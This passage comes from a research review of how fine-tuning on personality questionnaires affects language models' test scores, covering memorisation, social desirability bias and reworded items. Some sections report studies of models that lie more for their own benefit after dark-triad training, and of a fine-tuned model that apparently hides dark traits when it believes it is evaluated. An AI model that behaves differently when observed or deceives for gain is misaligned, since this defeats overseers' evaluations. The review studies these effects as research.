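Their results indicate that GPT-5 has memorised much of the BFI and has probably seen the other three inventories, and that the two Claude models have memorised substantial parts of the BFI and the PVQ-40. Nearly all the models, including those with no clear sign of memorisation, can identify which trait a BFI item measures, and many can also identify which answer raises the score.

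### Recognising a personality test

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found that models of that period could recognize a personality test from very few of its items. After seeing five randomly chosen items from a 100-item Big Five questionnaire, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey with over 90% accuracy, compared with 45% for GPT-3.5.

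The answers also changed with the number of items in the prompt. Salecha and colleagues presented between 1 and 20 items at a time, starting a new session for each batch. When the batch size went from 1 to 20, GPT-4's extraversion score rose from 3.00 to 3.74 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift over the five traits was 0.82 points, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, always towards the end of the scale that people regard as desirable. Psychologists call this social desirability bias. With 10 items per prompt, the shift was 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3 and 0.18 for Llama 2.

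A longer prompt could change answers even if the model did not recognise a test. To check this, Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey but showed it only one item, and found about the same shift as when they showed it five items together. Paraphrased items produced a similar bias, so memorised wording was not the cause. Rewriting every item in reverse-keyed form, using negations, roughly halved GPT-4's shift, from 1.22 human standard deviations to 0.54, so a tendency to agree with everything can't account for all of it.

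These models are old, and there seems to be no direct replication on the models of 2025 and 2026. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) comes closest. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1 on questionnaires about anxiety, depression, alcohol and lifestyle. Each model answered as a random member of the public, seeing either one item at a time or all items together. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were significantly healthier when the items appeared together. GPT-4o mini's depression score, for example, fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. On the alcohol questionnaire, however, the same model reported more drinking when the items appeared together.

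O'Malley is cautious about the cause because the design can't separate recognising the test from other effects of a longer prompt. On the anxiety and depression questionnaires, answers to isolated items were at or slightly above the middle of the scale, so some of the apparent illness may have been a tendency to choose a middle option when there is little context.

Newer models can identify which answers look good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families 50 invented personalities to adopt. The models then rated 60 Big Five items, once under instructions to be honest and once under instructions to make the best possible impression. Under the second instructions, all nine shifted towards the desirable end of all five traits. When the models instead had to compare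 pairs of statements that were about equally desirable, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained statistically significant. Because the models were told to look good, the experiment doesn't show whether they would do the same without that instruction if they recognised that they were taking a test.

Ordinary questionnaire scores don't settle that question. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness on the BFI, compared with 3.55 in a human sample, and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with 3.04. Its extraversion was 3.10, slightly below the human average of 3.18. The pattern looks like social desirability on every trait except extraversion, but it could equally come from training a model to be a calm and careful assistant, in which case the answers might describe its usual output quite well.

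A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are abilities that vary independently. The 2024 results are a good reason to check for a shift in a newer model, but the shift could be much larger or smaller.

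### What this means for fine-tuning

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on sociable dialogues after making sure that they contain no BFI items or paraphrases. The model can already identify "Is talkative" as a measure of extraversion and "Is reserved" as an item where agreement lowers the score. Training can therefore raise its extraversion score just by making it answer as an extravert would, because the model can use what it has already learned to work out the answer to each item.

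In BIG5-CHAT, a short instruction was enough to bring the untrained model's extraversion score close to the maximum, with no change to the weights. Fine-tuning that acts much like a standing instruction to be extraverted could produce a similar rise. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) gave models a person's answers to 20 Big Five items and asked them to fill in other psychological scales for the same person. The models' answers closely reproduced the correlations between those scales in people. If a model can produce a whole profile from a little information about a trait, agreement between several questionnaires is weaker evidence about a model than about a person.

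A rise in a model's extraversion score after fine-tuning can be informative even if the model already knew the BFI. A psychologist who knows the inventory by heart can still answer it honestly, and a model that has become more sociable should score higher whether or not it knows the key. But a model that has only learned to describe itself as an extravert would also score higher. Keeping the inventory out of the fine-tuning data rules out direct training on the answers, but the developer still can't tell from the score which change occurred.

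The remedy depends on whether the model relies on memory or on understanding. If it relies on memorised items, new wording should weaken the effect. If it works out the trait from the item, an ordinary paraphrase will change little, and the test needs cue-reduced items, which measure the trait without naming it or using obvious trait words. To check whether memory plays a role, a researcher could run the masked-keyword test before fine-tuning, then compare the later rise in scores on items whose keyword the model recovered with the rise on the others. A larger rise on the recovered items would suggest that memory contributed, although those items may also be simpler or more typical of the trait.

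This check is worth running on the exact model a study will fine-tune, because little of the existing evidence covers the models researchers usually choose. The BIG5-CHAT and PAPI experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The smallest model of known size that Han and colleagues tested has 14 billion parameters, and it showed little sign of having memorised the BFI. They didn't test any version of the IPIP-NEO.

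Test recognition creates a more practical risk. If a researcher measures extraversion one item at a time before training and with 20 items per prompt afterwards, a model like GPT-4 would appear to gain about 0.7 points even without training. Using the same procedure both times removes this error, but fine-tuning may also change how much the model's answers shift when it recognizes a test. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), a study of surveys about social groups, found particularly strong social desirability effects in instruction-tuned models. Training on informal dialogue might weaken these effects, and a model that stopped giving flattering answers would then score higher on neuroticism even if its writing were no more anxious. Testing the model with both single items and full questionnaires, before and after training, would show whether the gap between the two had changed.

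## What happens when models are trained on questionnaire items?

A model can learn a questionnaire in pretraining without being trained to give particular answers to it. Several research groups have fine-tuned models on such answers and then tested them on other items or on tasks without a questionnaire. The change extended well beyond the trained items in some cases, but was limited to the survey in others.

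### Student essays with questionnaire answers added

In their essay experiment, Rajput and colleagues used 2,467 student essays averaging about 770 words. Each writer was labeled high or low on each Big Five trait, giving 32 possible profiles. During training, they prompted the model for an essay by a person who was, for example, "positive" in openness and "negative" in conscientiousness, and the model learned to produce an essay by a student with that profile.

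They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.2-3B, Gemma-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 with SFT. On the four open models, they also used DPO and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). Like DPO, ORPO learns from preferred and rejected replies, but it needs no reference copy of the model. The rejected replies were essays by students with other profiles.

A second condition added about half of the IPIP-NEO's items to the training prompts, with answers generated to fit the writer's labels. The model was still trained to write the essay. Each essay appeared twice, once with ideal answers and once with random answers that had the right average for each trait.

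The test prompt named all five target traits and told the model to answer "as if" it had them. A trait counted as high if its average score was above 3 and low if it was below, and a profile counted as a match only if all five traits matched the target.

Fine-tuning made the answers less variable. For the four models with published figures, the variance averaged 1.76 before training, 1.35 after SFT on essays and 1.31 after SFT on essays with questionnaire answers. It fell for every model in all three answer formats (numbers, words and letters).

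The fall in variance is less clearly an improvement. Rajput and colleagues describe the figure as variance over the 32 profiles. A model that followed the prompt perfectly might answer "I love large parties" with 5 for half of the profiles and 1 for the other half, a variance of 4. If the calculation pooled answers across profiles, the fall could partly mean that the trained models distinguished less between profiles.

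The number of profiles matched, out of 32, was low throughout:

| Model | Untuned | Essays only (SFT / DPO / ORPO) | Essays and questionnaire (SFT / DPO / ORPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 1 |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 2 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2 | 2 / 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 / 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 1 / – / – | 2 / – / – |

Guessing would match one of the 32 profiles on average, as would giving the same profile every time regardless of the prompt. The best result in the table, 3 of 32, came from a model with no fine-tuning.

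### What the exact-match test could detect

Requiring all five traits to be right is strict. A model that gets each trait right with probability p, independently of the others, gets all five right with probability p⁵. The best result was 3 matches out of 32, or 9.4%. The fifth root of 0.094 is about 0.62, so one would expect this result from a model that gets each trait right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At 70% per trait, one would expect about 5 matches, and at 80% about 10.

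Rajput and colleagues put the single-trait results of earlier studies at roughly 60 to 80% and report similar results of their own. They argue that the earlier studies overstated their success by scoring one trait at a time. This criticism is fair for anyone who claims to have reproduced a whole personality. But a model that got one of five traits wrong in every profile would be 80% accurate and never match a full profile, so a low exact-match score doesn't show that training failed to change any trait.

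The counts are also too small to compare individual models. A guessing model would match three or more profiles about 8% of the time. Rajput and colleagues trained each configuration once, so we can't tell how much a second run would differ. Adding the questionnaire never changed a result in the table by more than one profile. If it had raised single-trait accuracy from 55% to 65%, the expected number of matches would have gone from 1.6 to 3.7, but chance alone would move the difference by about 2.

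The pooled results are somewhat more informative. The 13 fine-tuned configurations in each condition made 15 matches without the questionnaire and 16 with it, out of 416 attempts. A ten-point gain in every configuration would have raised the total from about 21 to 48, so the results are evidence against a large, general benefit, but they can't rule out a small one or one limited to certain models.

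The researchers repeated the experiment on "uncensored" versions of three models, which have weaker safety restrictions. The total rose from 11 to 17 out of 288. This looks more promising, but the untuned Llama 3.1-8B also went from one match in the half of the results without questionnaires to three in the half with them, and fine-tuning can't explain that change.

Several things probably explain why the questionnaire answers made so little difference. During training, the model received the answers as input and learned to write the essay, while the test required it to produce answers. Unless the training loss also covered the prompt, the model never practised answering. By default, the released code also tests on the half of the items left out of training, where memorised answers would not directly help. The test prompt also names the target traits, so even an untuned model has most of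 the information it needs.

Two features of the experiment may have kept all the scores low. The numeric scale ran from 1 for "Very much like me" to 5 for "Not like me at all", so a model that treated 5 as agreement would have produced the opposite profile. The essays are also weak evidence of personality. A classifier that Li and colleagues trained on the same collection of essays for BIG5-CHAT was only 50 to 60% accurate. A model that was right on 60% of single traits would match about 2.5 of the 32 profiles.

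The experiment therefore tests whether questionnaire answers help a model learn personality from essays. It gives little information about what happens when a model memorises the answers.

### Training on dialogue instead

BIG5-CHAT has no questionnaire answers in its training data, yet its models moved much further on both inventories. One way to summarise the results is to subtract the average score of models meant to show low levels of a trait from that of models meant to show high levels, which gives a difference of at most 4 points.

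| Model and inventory | Instruction only | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, BFI | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, IPIP-NEO | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3-70B, BFI | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3-70B, IPIP-NEO | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

An instruction naming the trait and its level produced most of the change in scores without training, and the trained models also received this instruction at test time.

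The dialogues contain some statements that resemble questionnaire items. In one published sample, a character with high neuroticism is "still feeling pretty anxious about everything" and expects something else to go wrong, which is close to the IPIP-NEO item "Worry about things". In the high-extraversion reply to the same message, the speaker just offers thanks and suggests celebrating with a drink, which is further from any item. A search of all 100,000 dialogues would show how common such statements are. Some overlap is unavoidable because anxious people talk about being anxious, and removing every such remark would remove part of the trait from the data.

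The two inventories sometimes disagreed sharply, although the researchers trained on neither. After DPO on the 8B model, the BFI neuroticism score was 3.5 for the high version and 1.1 for the low version, while the IPIP-NEO scores were 3.8 and 3.7. If the researchers had trained on BFI items, readers might have wrongly attributed the whole difference to leakage. Studies that measure leakage as a gap between two inventories therefore need to compare it with the gap the same inventories produce when neither was in the training data.

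Li and colleagues also tried prompts made of adjectives such as "talkative" and "assertive", many of which appear in the questionnaires. With these prompts and no training, the 70B model's BFI difference reached the maximum of 4.0, higher than after SFT or DPO. They considered this comparison circular and left it out of their main results. The adjectives also describe the traits in more detail than a one-word label, so it's unclear from these figures how much of the gain came from the shared words.

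The ranking was different when they had the models reply to new social situations instead of questionnaire items and used a classifier to judge whether each reply showed the intended trait. DPO did best, while SFT was about as good as prompting. This test gives better evidence of a change in ordinary text than either inventory does. It is still fairly close to the training, because the classifier was trained on the same collection of Facebook posts as the generator that wrote the training dialogues.

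### Training only on dark-triad items

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, trained models only on questionnaire items. They used 36 items on Machiavellianism, 40 on narcissism and 64 on psychopathy, but had to drop 20 of the psychopathy items for OpenAI's models because they broke the company's usage policies. Each training example paired a question about how the model would respond to a statement with an extreme answer, such as "I would answer that I strongly agree with that statement".

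They reworded some items so that the correct answer was "agree" half the time and "disagree" the other half. They also trained "light" models on the same items with every answer reversed. With seven base models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, this produced 56 fine-tuned models.

The SD-3, the short dark-triad questionnaire, served as the held-out test. These are the average changes from the untuned models on its five-point scale:

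| Trained on items about | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +1.49 | +0.95 | +1.70 |
| Narcissism | +1.08 | +1.04 | +1.20 |
| Psychopathy | +1.23 | +0.79 | +1.42 |
| All three | +1.26 | +1.11 | +1.41 |

The light models moved the other way, averaging 1.89 over the whole questionnaire against a reported baseline of 2.73, although the three baseline subscale scores average only 2.51. Dark and light models saw the same items in the same format, so familiarity with the format can't explain why they moved in opposite directions.

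Lulla and colleagues take the SD-3 results as evidence of generalisation because the SD-3 shares no items with the training questionnaires. But it does contain close paraphrases of some training items. The narcissism questionnaire used in training includes "I insist upon getting the respect that is due me", and the SD-3 includes "I insist on getting the respect I deserve". Some of the rise in narcissism scores may come from pairs like this. However, training on narcissism also raised psychopathy by 1.20 points, which paraphrases of narcissism items can't easily explain, so the change was broader than memorised answers.

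The effect of training was also broader than the intended trait. Psychopathy scores rose most in every row of the table, whichever items the model had trained on. Psychopathy had the lowest baseline, so it had more room to rise, and the three traits are also correlated in people. Still, the scores fit a general shift towards antisocial answers at least as well as three separate personalities.

The effects extended to tasks that didn't ask for a self-description, including two sets of moral dilemmas. Causing harm is wrong on any common view in the first set and serves a greater good in the second. Models trained on all three sets of items accepted harm in 44% of the first set and 72% of the second, compared with 22% and 50% for untuned models. The increase of about 22 points in both sets could reflect greater tolerance of harm or a greater readiness to say yes. Dilemmas in which "yes" is the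 harmless answer would help separate the two explanations.

In a deception game, the same models lied for their own benefit in 48% of cases, up from 34%. They told the truth for someone else's benefit in 77% of cases, down slightly from 80%. They seem to have become more willing to lie when it benefited them, without becoming much less honest in general.

These are still short choices in single prompts. Fine-tuning had made the models so prone to brief answers that they followed other instructions poorly, which would make an open conversation hard to interpret. The results also varied a lot, with standard deviations above 1 point for the dark models' psychopathy scores, so the averages probably hide large differences between base models.

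It is surprising that such short answers had so much effect. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) describes a search for internal features that separate antisocial from prosocial replies to 140 items from the same four questionnaires. Bare statements of strong agreement or disagreement gave no useful contrast, so the researchers needed replies of two or three sentences. Fine-tuning is a different procedure from finding features, so the results don't conflict. Perhaps the short answers worked in fine-tuning because the models had already learned in pretraining what sort of person would give them.

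Lulla and colleagues connect their findings to emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, for example on insecure code, leads to harmful output on unrelated subjects. This is a reason to be cautious about applying their result to the Big Five. Agreeing with manipulative statements goes against the safety training of most commercial models, and fine-tuning that overrides safety training may have unusually wide effects. Agreeing that one loves large parties doesn't conflict with safety training, so the effects of fine-tuning on such items may spread less.

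### Do models act on trained self-descriptions?

A similar experiment on values shows in more detail where transfer succeeds and fails. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, wrote 594 statements about ten values. One statement about achievement was "I am always eager to set high standards and work diligently to meet them." The model rated, from 1 to 6, how much each statement motivated its actions.

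To weaken one value, they trained the model to rate every statement about that value 1 and repeat its original ratings for the other nine values. They also trained a control model on the same prompts with all the original ratings. The control had equal practice with the survey format, so a difference between the two models should come from the changed ratings.

On statements left out of training, ratings of the target value fell by an average of 2.26 points for Falcon3 7B, 2.39 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.57 for Qwen3 8B. Ratings of the other values moved by 0.18 to 0.56 points, so by this measure the training was effective and specific.

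They then tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, the writer has recently got out of debt and refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model with a lower commitment to security should be more likely to blame the writer. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value at stake and the verdict that a lower commitment to that value would favour. Two people checked the labels on 290 posts and generally found them reasonable.

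The measure of success was a weighted sum of the changes in each possible verdict's probability. The weights were +1 for the expected verdict, −1 for the opposite verdict and +0.5 for a third verdict. For example, a shift of 9 percentage points from the opposite verdict to the expected one would give a gain of 18. Average gains were 5.1 for Falcon, 10.6 for Llama and 18.5 for Qwen. The models' judgments did shift on situations absent from the survey, but the shifts were modest, and most would not change the model's final verdict.

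Conformity was the clear failure. Its ratings on the held-out survey statements fell after training, as intended, but its gain on the forum posts was slightly negative for all three models, between −2.4 and −3.6. An evaluation that used only the survey statements would have counted conformity as a success.

Nie and colleagues traced the failure partly to the wording of the training statements. About 75% of the conformity statements used words of restraint, such as "follow", "obey" and "rules", while statements about most other values more often described something to do. When GPT-4o rewrote the conformity statements in more active terms, the gains rose to between 2.0 and 3.6. Rewriting the statements for three successful values in terms of restraint reduced transfer in every model. For universalism on Qwen, the gain fell from 14.6 to −11.8. So two sets of items for the same value can have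 very different effects outside the survey.

The researchers also tested two values, achievement and power, in text-based games that reward players for points and achievements. Weakening the achievement value lowered all three models' game scores by between 3 and 10 points. Weakening the power value raised one model's score and lowered the other two models' scores. The survey statements about power mostly concerned legitimate authority, wealth and reputation, which may have little to do with seizing power in a game.

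The experiment shows that a model can act on self-descriptions it was trained to give, but may do so for one value and not another. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) similarly found that language models' self-reports and behaviour often do not match, even without training on questionnaire answers. However, the experiment studied values rather than personality traits, and all of its tests limited the model to a fixed set of choices.

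### No direct measurement of the inflation

None of these experiments compares the score change on trained items with the change on matched untrained items, so they don't show how many points training on an item adds beyond the general change in the trait.

Rajput and colleagues came close to comparing scores on trained and untrained items. They split the IPIP-NEO in two, put only one part in the training prompts, and tested on the other. Running the same test on the trained part would complete the comparison, although it would measure the effect of including answers in a prompt, not of training a model to produce them.

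The value experiment allows a rough guess at the leakage gap. Suppose the original ratings averaged 4.5 on the six-point scale. A model that learned every trained statement perfectly would rate them all 1, a fall of 3.5 points. Ratings of the untrained statements fell by about 2.4 points, so the gap would be about 1.1 points. The true figure depends on the original ratings and on how well the model learned the trained statements. The gap would be larger on a different kind of test, because the untrained statements came from the same set as the trained ones and used the same prompts.

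Measuring the score inflation directly would require pairs of items similar in meaning, strength and keying. Researchers could train one model on one item from each pair and a second model on the others, then compare each model's scores on the two halves. Training the models on opposite halves removes the effect of any difference in difficulty between them. Paired items must not be paraphrases of each other, because that would hide the inflation.

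### Leakage and real change together

A model can memorise answers and acquire the trait in the same training run. The dark-triad models learned extreme answers to a few dozen statements and also lied more for their own benefit. In the conformity case, the survey answers changed, but the judgments did not change to match. In both cases, a test on the trained items would presumably have shown a large effect.

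A higher questionnaire score is weak evidence that training induced a trait if the questionnaire's items were in the training data. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that training induced the trait. If the items were not in the training data, a large rise in the score might have a 90% chance of occurring when the trait is present and a 20% chance when it is absent, so seeing the rise would increase the researcher's confidence to 82%. If the items were in the training data, those chances might be 99% and 95%, and the same rise would increase confidence only to 51%. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever memorised answers make a high score likely whether or not the trait is present.

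A low score can also mislead. *ANCHOR* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-235B on 598 scenario replies written to show dark personality traits, then gave it the SD-3, which was not in the training data. Under standard conditions the model scored low on dark traits, especially psychopathy. When the prompt described the evaluation as internal and encouraged honesty, the model scored high, a difference of 1.04 points.

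The researchers concluded that the model had learned to hide its traits when observed. The assurance of privacy might also have prompted darker answers, much as a trait label would. In either case, a single standard questionnaire would have missed most of what the model could express after training, even though there was no leakage.

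## Does the score survive when the items are reworded?

If fine-tuning taught a model to answer a particular set of statements and little else, its score should drop when a researcher changes the statements. Rewording the items is an easy way to check, because it requires neither a new inventory nor access to the training data. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the new wording has in common with the old.

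### Four ways to change an item

One BFI item has people rate whether they see themselves as someone who "is outgoing, sociable". A researcher could change it in four ways:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| New prompt or answer format | "is outgoing, sociable", with options A to E instead of 1 to 5, or with the scale reversed |
| Paraphrase | "is friendly and enjoys company" |
| Cue-reduced item | "leaves a party with three new phone numbers" |
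| New item for the same facet | "prefers sociable hobbies to quiet, solitary ones" |

The cue-reduced version comes from *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025). The new item is adapted from one of the descriptions behind the TRAIT test, and the paraphrase is invented.

Changing the response format tests whether the model learned a symbol instead of an answer. Suppose the training data paired an extraversion item with the digit 5, on a scale where 5 meant strong agreement. The researcher then reverses the scale, so that 1 means strong agreement. If the model still produces 5, it is disagreeing with the statement, and its extraversion score falls. If it switches to 1, it has learned to agree with the statement, but it may still have memorised the sentence.

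Paraphrasing an item tests whether the model has memorised its wording. If training raised the score by two points on the original item but hardly changed it on the paraphrase, it mostly affected the response to that one sentence. If the score rose equally on both, the model connects the answer with the meaning of the statement, though it may still have learned that answer from the questionnaire.

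Cue-reduced items are harder because a model that has learned to describe itself as an extravert can't rely on words like "outgoing" and has to connect behaviour such as collecting three new phone numbers with being sociable. If its score rises on these items, that shows the change extends to statements about specific behaviour. If the score doesn't rise, that suggests the change depended on obvious trait words, provided the rewritten items still measure extraversion.

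If the score also rises on a new item about different behaviour, training has affected more than the content of the original item. A smaller rise is hard to interpret, because many sociable people also like quiet hobbies, and even a real increase in extraversion won't affect every item equally.

It is best to make these changes one at a time, because a researcher who changes the wording and the answer format together won't know which one lowered the score.

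### Sensitivity to wording without trait training

Each of these tests should measure the change in score from before fine-tuning to after, because rewording also affects the scores of models that nobody has trained on personality. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) reported significantly different scores for the same model under three prompts with the same meaning. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) compared several kinds of change to the test across eight models. On average, paraphrasing a BFI item changed the answer in 23% of cases, using a different instruction changed it in 37%, and reversing the order of the options changed it in 62%. A move from 4 to 5 counts the same as a move from 1 to 5 in these percentages, so they don't show how far the trait scores moved.

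Psychologists expect two equivalent versions of a test to give the same result, a property they call parallel-forms reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) treats shifts in results caused by changing option labels or scale order as failures of this reliability.

The problem persists in more recent open models. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave the BFI to 13 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used five versions each of the instruction, the item, the answer symbols and the wording of a persona, and compared the probabilities each model gave to the five answers. On their measure, moving all the probability from answer 3 to answer 4 counts as a distance of 1. The average distance between two equivalent prompts was between 0.50 and 1.05 for every model, and 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B.

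In most of these models, the instruction and the answer symbols mattered more than the wording of the item. A very small model could pass a paraphrase test only because it hardly uses the item at all, which Schwager and colleagues suspect is true of Llama-3.2-1B.

Rewording the items seems to affect larger models more. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, created 100 paraphrases of each item in the BFI and the SD-3. Paraphrasing made answers significantly more variable than shuffling the question order did in models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not in smaller ones. The larger group had only four models, so the size at which wording starts to matter is uncertain. The extent of the rewriting probably matters too. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) found questionnaires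 the most prompt-sensitive of the methods it compared, and suggests that the more aggressive rewriting of the questions contributed to this.

Rewording the items can change a study's conclusion even when answers to the original and paraphrased items are highly correlated. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 between models' answers to 62 political statements and their answers to paraphrases. Yet on economic issues, the number of models whose answers shifted reliably in a particular direction between English and Spanish rose from one of five with the official wording to four with the paraphrases. A fine-tuning study also depends on a difference, the one between scores before and after training, and rewording could change that difference even if most answers stay similar.

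### Making the trait harder to recognise

Paraphrasing an item usually leaves what it measures just as obvious. Song and colleagues rewrote all 44 items of the BFI and all 40 items of the PVQ-40, the values questionnaire, to make the trait or value less obvious, but kept the answer format and the keying. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". Eight open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters answered both versions.

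The researchers first checked whether the rewriting worked. They tested how often an embedding model matched an item to the right trait or value, and how well the language models recognised what each item measured.

Their main outcome was eta-squared (η²), the share of the variation in item scores explained by which trait each item measures. Suppose a model scores 5 and 4 on two extraversion items, and 2 and 1 on two neuroticism items. The overall mean is 3, and the squared distances from it sum to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. Replacing each score with the average for its trait gives 4.5, 4.5, 1.5 and 1.5, whose squared distances from the mean sum to 9. Eta-squared is therefore 9 / 10 = 0.9.

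If the extraversion items had scored 5 and 2 and the neuroticism items 4 and 1, η² would be only 0.1. The only other pairing, 5 with 1 and 4 with 2, gives 0. The average over the three pairings is 0.33, so chance alone produces some apparent structure on average. The chance level for K traits and N items is (K − 1) / (N − 1), which is 0.093 for the BFI and 0.231 for the PVQ-40.

| Measure | Original items | Cue-reduced items | Chance level |
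|---|---|---|---|
| BFI: embedding matches the right trait | 0.773 | 0.477 | 0.20 |
| BFI: models recognise the trait (F1) | 0.85 | 0.68 | – |
| BFI: η² | 0.492 | 0.241 | 0.093 |
| PVQ-40: embedding matches the right value | 0.775 | 0.425 | 0.10 |
| PVQ-40: models recognise the value (F1) | 0.70 | 0.63 | – |
| PVQ-40: η² | 0.526 | 0.432 | 0.231 |

On the BFI, η² fell in all eight models after the items were reworded. If each model's η² were equally likely to rise or fall, all eight would fall once in 256 times, which is the reported p-value of .004. The share of variation that trait membership explained above the chance level fell by 63%. Four of the eight models still showed significantly more structure than chance.

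The PVQ-40 result is weaker, with eta-squared falling in five models and rising in three (p = .078). The rewriting also did less to hide the values from the language models, so it was a milder test than on the BFI.

Song and colleagues interpret the BFI result as strong evidence that models answer more consistently when they can easily recognise the trait. Nobody had trained these models to have a particular personality, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a fine-tuned score would survive rewording. Eta-squared (η²) also measures the pattern of answers rather than their level, so a model could have the same η² before and after fine-tuning even if its extraversion score rose by a full point.

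### Did the rewriting change what the items measure?

The η² may also be lower because some of the new items are worse measures. Song and colleagues report no test of whether people answer the two versions alike. They turned "remains calm in tense situations" into "was the one giving directions when the fire alarm went off", which could describe a bossy person as easily as a calm one. "Leaves a party with three new phone numbers" is harder to endorse than "is outgoing, sociable", since most sociable people don't do this at most parties.

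The new items also describe more specific events in a human life. A model can plausibly apply "is talkative" to its own writing, but it has no phone and doesn't go to parties. If it chooses the middle of the scale for such items, its answers will follow the traits less closely, even if removing the trait words had no effect.

There is some evidence that the new items were not just noisier. Their ranking of traits agreed better with the models' preferences among realistic replies, and added noise alone would not be expected to improve that agreement. A more direct control would be a third version that is as specific as the cue-reduced one but keeps the trait word, such as "is so talkative that conversations continue after everyone else has run out of ideas". Comparing these two versions would isolate the effect of the word.

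Rewriting items to suit a language model can change their meaning too. Tosato and colleagues replaced "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", which describes a harsh film critic as well as a depressed person. They acknowledge their adapted questionnaire lacks the validity of the original. Answers varied about as much on the adapted items as on the original items, so references to human life don't seem to explain most of the instability.

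### Base and instruction-tuned models

Song and colleagues also compared four base models, which had only been pretrained, with their instruction-tuned versions. This resembles a test of trait fine-tuning because it measures how further training affects answers to two wordings of the same questionnaire. They calculated the answers from the probabilities of the response options, so the η² values are not directly comparable with those in the previous table.

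| Questionnaire | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40, original | 0.417 | 0.613 |
| PVQ-40, cue-reduced | 0.453 | 0.447 |
| BFI, original | 0.379 | 0.361 |
| BFI, cue-reduced | 0.192 | 0.163 |

Instruction tuning increased η² in all four pairs on the original PVQ-40, but hardly changed the average on the cue-reduced version. Song and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthened the models' responses to values that were easy to recognise. If trait fine-tuning works the same way, it could raise the score on standard items much more than on items that describe the trait indirectly.

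This conclusion is tentative. With only four pairs, the smallest possible p-value is .0625, which is the value reported. The BFI showed no consistent pattern. For the original items, η² rose by 0.28 in one pair and fell by 0.36 in another. This is hard to explain by recognition alone, because the rewriting hid the traits in the BFI better than the values in the PVQ-40, so the BFI should have shown the clearer effect.

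### Passing is necessary but not sufficient

A score increase that disappears when the items are carefully paraphrased can't support the claim that a trait changed, but even one that remains is only modest evidence for it. A model that has learned to agree with "is outgoing, sociable" will probably also agree with "is friendly and enjoys company", just as it can answer a reworded question about geography.

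Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on half of the questions in a task benchmark. They trained it on either exact copies or rewritten versions with the same underlying content, then tested it on the original questions from both halves. On the reasoning benchmark MuSR, both kinds of training raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the trained and untrained halves.

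The model still benefited when the wording was new and when half of the questions were kept out of training. Accuracy on related benchmarks mostly stayed the same, but the lack of improvement on the comparison benchmark for MuSR is less informative because that benchmark was so difficult that the model scored near chance. Training on texts that had similar embeddings but did not duplicate any question produced almost no gain on MuSR, so familiarity with the subject can't explain the result.

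Reasoning questions have correct answers and require several steps, while a personality item requires a single rating. Spiesberger and colleagues' results therefore don't show how large the effect would be on the BFI. It may well be larger, because so many BFI items have nearly the same meaning. If so, a model trained on BFI items could pass a paraphrase test without becoming more extraverted in conversation.

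Rajput and colleagues' essay experiment showed that stable answers can also be wrong. A model that answers 3 to every item passes any rewording test.

A drop in score on reworded items can also be misleading. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models sometimes answered a question correctly and its paraphrase incorrectly, but the reverse was also common. Some of what looks like memorisation may be ordinary sensitivity to wording. The direction of the changes helps to distinguish them. Ordinary sensitivity should move some answers towards the trained trait and others away from it, while memorisation should lower scores on the reworded items fairly consistently.

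### A procedure for fine-tuned models

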